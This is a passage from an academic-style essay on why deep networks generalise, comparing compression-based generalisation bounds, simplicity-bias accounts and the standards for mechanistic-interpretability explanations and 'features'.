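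This is good advice, and several cases support it. Ranadive and colleagues' results suggest that many class-selective units are left over from early training, which nobody could have learned from the finished network alone. But a copy of the network saved during training does not by itself show why a feature appeared or whether the network uses it, only when it appeared. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as which property activates a neuron, can be made without studying training.

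### A guarantee that names no features

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that theorems several decades old already explain how a network that could memorise anything can still generalise. One of them, the countable hypothesis bound, limits a network's error on new examples without any reference to what its units detect. The proof has three steps:

1. Before seeing the data, give every possible network $h$ a positive weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. This is the prior.
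2. For any one network chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on $n$ random training examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
3. For each network, choose the $\varepsilon$ that makes this chance equal to $\delta P(h)$. The chance that any network at all exceeds its limit is then at most $\delta$.

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

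$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound holds for every network at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces. It is tighter for networks with a higher prior weight. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to probability distributions over networks.

A natural choice is to give more weight to networks with shorter descriptions. If a network compresses to $C$ bits in a format fixed beforehand, we can replace $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ with $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. The table shows the result for a network that fits 50,000 training examples perfectly, with $\delta = 0.05$.

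| Network | File size in bits | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses to 1 kilobyte | 8,000 | 24% |
| Compresses to 10 kilobytes | 80,000 | 74% |
| Has memorised random labels from 10 classes | At least about 166,000 | 107% |
| Has a million 32-bit weights, not compressed | 32 million | 1,489% |

A limit above 100% guarantees nothing. The third row holds because a random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so 50,000 random labels almost certainly cannot be stored in much less than 50,000 times that space. The bound can therefore differ between a network that has found a pattern and one that has memorised shuffled labels, whereas Rademacher complexity is the same for both. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this family to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

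The bound doesn't explain why training finds a network that compresses well. Wilson's answer is a "soft inductive bias", which allows every solution but favours simple ones. Suppose we fit a curve $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots$ with many powers of $x$ and penalise the weights by

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Higher powers are penalised more heavily, so if the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve will be nearly straight. The same model can still use its higher powers to fit pure noise.

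Nobody adds such a penalty to an ordinary neural network. Wilson suggests that simple solutions are easy to find because they occupy much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that overfit. They occupy more space, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), because many different settings of the weights compute the same simple function. Wilson also cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a network that fitted the training data. Networks found this way generalised about as well as networks from standard training.

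The toy problem with six inputs shows how guessing and gradient descent can agree. Any solution that fits its four training examples has some shared weight $s$ and four private weights of $1 - s$. If we draw weights from a standard bell curve and keep only those that fit, the probability of each $s$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(s^2 + 4(1-s)^2\right)}$$

This is highest at $s = 0.8$, the value that gradient descent reached. One fairly large shared weight allows four private weights to be small, and small weights are more common. Gradient descent is much faster than guessing, and it is also more consistent here because individual guesses vary around this value.

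If such results hold for large networks, the learning rule matters less than Lillicrap and Kording suggest, and the architecture and data matter more. Wilson accepts that the optimiser can improve generalisation, but denies that good generalisation requires a special optimiser.

### What the guarantee leaves unexplained

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that appeals to simplicity leave the explanation incomplete. The classical guarantees for limited classes of models hold whatever the world is like. But the newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual models, and a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. For example, a format that makes one network's file short can make another's long.

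Compression bounds give a useful guarantee only if some network that the chosen format can compress also fits the data. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the existence of such networks to the structure in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is an assumption about the data that itself needs explaining. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly describes the bounds as capturing how well the learner's preferences match the data.

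The objection is only to treating the guarantee as a full explanation. Once someone has fixed the format and measured the file and the training error, the limit still holds for new examples from the same source. Wilson also says that real data tend to be simple in the relevant sense, so the remaining dispute is about why. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three answers: the world itself is simple, people collect and sort data in ways that make simple patterns available, or particular kinds of data have particular regularities. The last is the easiest to test. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that real images have characteristic statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

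Even a tight bound leaves out much that matters about a particular network. Both XOR networks have short descriptions and no training errors, and the bound holds for both because it covers only new examples in which $x_3 = 0$. It doesn't cover the rows with $x_3 = 1$, where one network succeeds and the other mostly fails. Similarly, a classifier that recognises tench by the angler's fingers could have the same file size and training error as one that recognises the fish. The bound would limit how many photographs each gets wrong, but wouldn't help predict which ones.

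Simplicity can also cause failures. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts earlier findings that an extreme preference for simplicity can make networks rely on the simplest feature alone, which makes them more vulnerable when the data change. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when this will happen. They treat learning as choosing the shortest two-part message:

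$$\text{length} = \text{bits to describe the rule} + \text{bits to describe the data, given the rule}$$

Suppose a misleading shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example to specify, while a more complicated feature takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total message for fewer than 2,500 examples, and the complicated feature does for more. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts. This is an account of training, but using it to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar data requires naming the features.

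Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two approaches differently, calculating a separate bound for each trained network from the eigenvalues of its learned features. These eigenvalues measure how much the activations vary in different directions. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those based on a network's size or the product of its weight norms. Rotating a layer's activations does not change the eigenvalues. In Bau and colleagues' experiment, rotation did not change generalisation either, but it removed most of the units that matched a concept. A theory of generalisation can therefore use a network's learned features whether or not its individual units match concepts that people can name.

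No general theory has settled the matter. Simon and colleagues still list as open questions whether deep networks minimise some precise kind of complexity, and whether the sparse features that interpretability researchers study would result from this. They think accounts based on simplicity or compression need a theory of training to show how real networks achieve either, and they propose a "learning mechanics" that predicts average behaviour instead of bounding the worst case. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also calls the generalisation of very large networks a central open question.

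### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Training data reflect regularities in the world, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. Learning them gives the network internal structure, so explaining how it generalises means exposing that structure.

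They require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to have four properties:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network, and not the prompts, tools and other software around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not only to convenient idealisations.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the causes from input to output, step by step, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show that it is wrong.

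They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The explanation "it detects cats" could be behaviourally faithful, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the activations.

Most labels in this field fail these standards, but an explanation can meet them without explaining why a network generalises. For example, "Exactly one of the three inputs is on" faithfully describes the XOR network that gets three of its four unseen rows wrong. Faithfulness depends on how the description relates to the network, whereas generalisation also depends on how the network relates to the task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the world's regularities in their argument, but an explanation can meet all four criteria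 without mentioning them.

The criteria also exclude some good explanations of generalisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. Yet that account correctly predicted when networks would stop generalising, which the description of the rotation algorithm doesn't do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining mechanistic interpretability, and they accept that other approaches can be useful. Their criteria are a better guide to how a network computes its answers than to why training produced that computation.

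They also hold that a network has a single underlying explanation. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one small network, which makes this harder to believe. Requiring explanations to match the activations more closely would eliminate some of them, but Sutter and colleagues showed that how well an explanation matches depends on which maps researchers allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the programme can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They acknowledge that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of unreliable rules of thumb.

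### Explanations as tools

According to Simon and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability has split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted interventions. A pragmatist can treat a feature description as a scientific model and keep it if it helps to predict or control the network, just as meteorologists use weather maps without believing that the lines on them exist in the sky.

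Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best level of detail depends on what the explanation is for, since roughly steering a model takes less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. But they still want the explanation to describe something real.

The best description for prediction may not be the best one for control. In Li and colleagues' bracket models, for example, attention heads were useful for forecasting but not for repair. A pragmatist also has no reason to prefer readable labels for their own sake, and would use Smith and colleagues' linear probe rather than their autoencoder latents to detect harmful requests.

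Researchers can score a description only on the tests they have run. The "living room" latent looked excellent until Kantamneni and colleagues tried it in French. A mechanism can justify predictions about untested inputs, as the rotation algorithm does for modular addition, which is a practical reason to look for one. When nobody can find a mechanism, testing on a wider range of inputs may be the best alternative.

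### The trouble with "feature"

Simon and colleagues also list the definition of a feature as an open problem. Good evidence supports a modest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some directions in a layer's activations stand for recognisable properties and affect the output. In a much stronger version, a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with one meaning that a person could name. Cataloguing every feature would give a complete understanding of a network only if the strong version were true.

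One problem is deciding what counts as a single feature. "Dog" might be one feature or a combination of breeds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but a large autoencoder could give each of the nine combinations its own latent. With enough latents, it could assign one to every training example, and the labels would then only list the data, even if they were all accurate.

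A useful internal variable may not correspond to any property that people would recognise in the input. A program that repeats an operation five times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at the inputs that made the counter high might never work out what it was for, because that depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a more basic objection: a system can behave as though it knows something without storing that knowledge anywhere as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions gave that move a better average result. The program stores the final score, but no part of it has to represent why the move is good. Similarly, a network might reliably pursue a goal without having a "goal" feature for researchers to find.

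Defenders of interpretability can reasonably reply that they don't need the strong version. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat features as unseen entities that researchers propose and test, as physicists do with subatomic particles, and don't assume that every feature is a direction. Causal abstraction identifies variables by the effects of changing them, whether or not they have convenient names. Geneticists worked productively with genes long before anyone knew what they were made of. But Mendel's theory predicted the proportions of tall and short pea plants in later generations, and a label on a latent seldom gives such a precise prediction. A loose definition does less harm when researchers have a test that could disprove a proposed feature.

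### Where the positions conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are answering different questions. In modular addition, for example, the description of the rotation algorithm is compatible with the account of why training favours it, so a researcher can accept both and a pragmatist can use either.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that large networks have compact descriptions that people can understand, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's programme requires such descriptions. Compression bounds don't show that they exist, because a short description need not be understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

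Lillicrap and Kording cite work suggesting that networks trained on ImageNet can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 3.2 million bits, while a list of the correct labels for the 1.28 million training images would take about 12.8 million. If the compressed network still gets most of the labels right, it must capture regularities in the images. But nobody could read 100,000 numbers and see what those regularities are. Those who think descriptions of features can explain generalisation need a description that is both short and readable, and they could show that they had one by using it to write a working classifier by hand.

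Hasson and colleagues disagree with the optimists about what a description of a network's features would contain. If the network only interpolates, an accurate description will be a long list of local fits, and the network should perform worse on inputs further from its training data. If it has learned a general rule, it should keep working wherever the rule applies. Researchers can test for this difference by training a network on part of a range and testing it well outside that part, though a single network may well use a rule for some inputs and interpolate for others.
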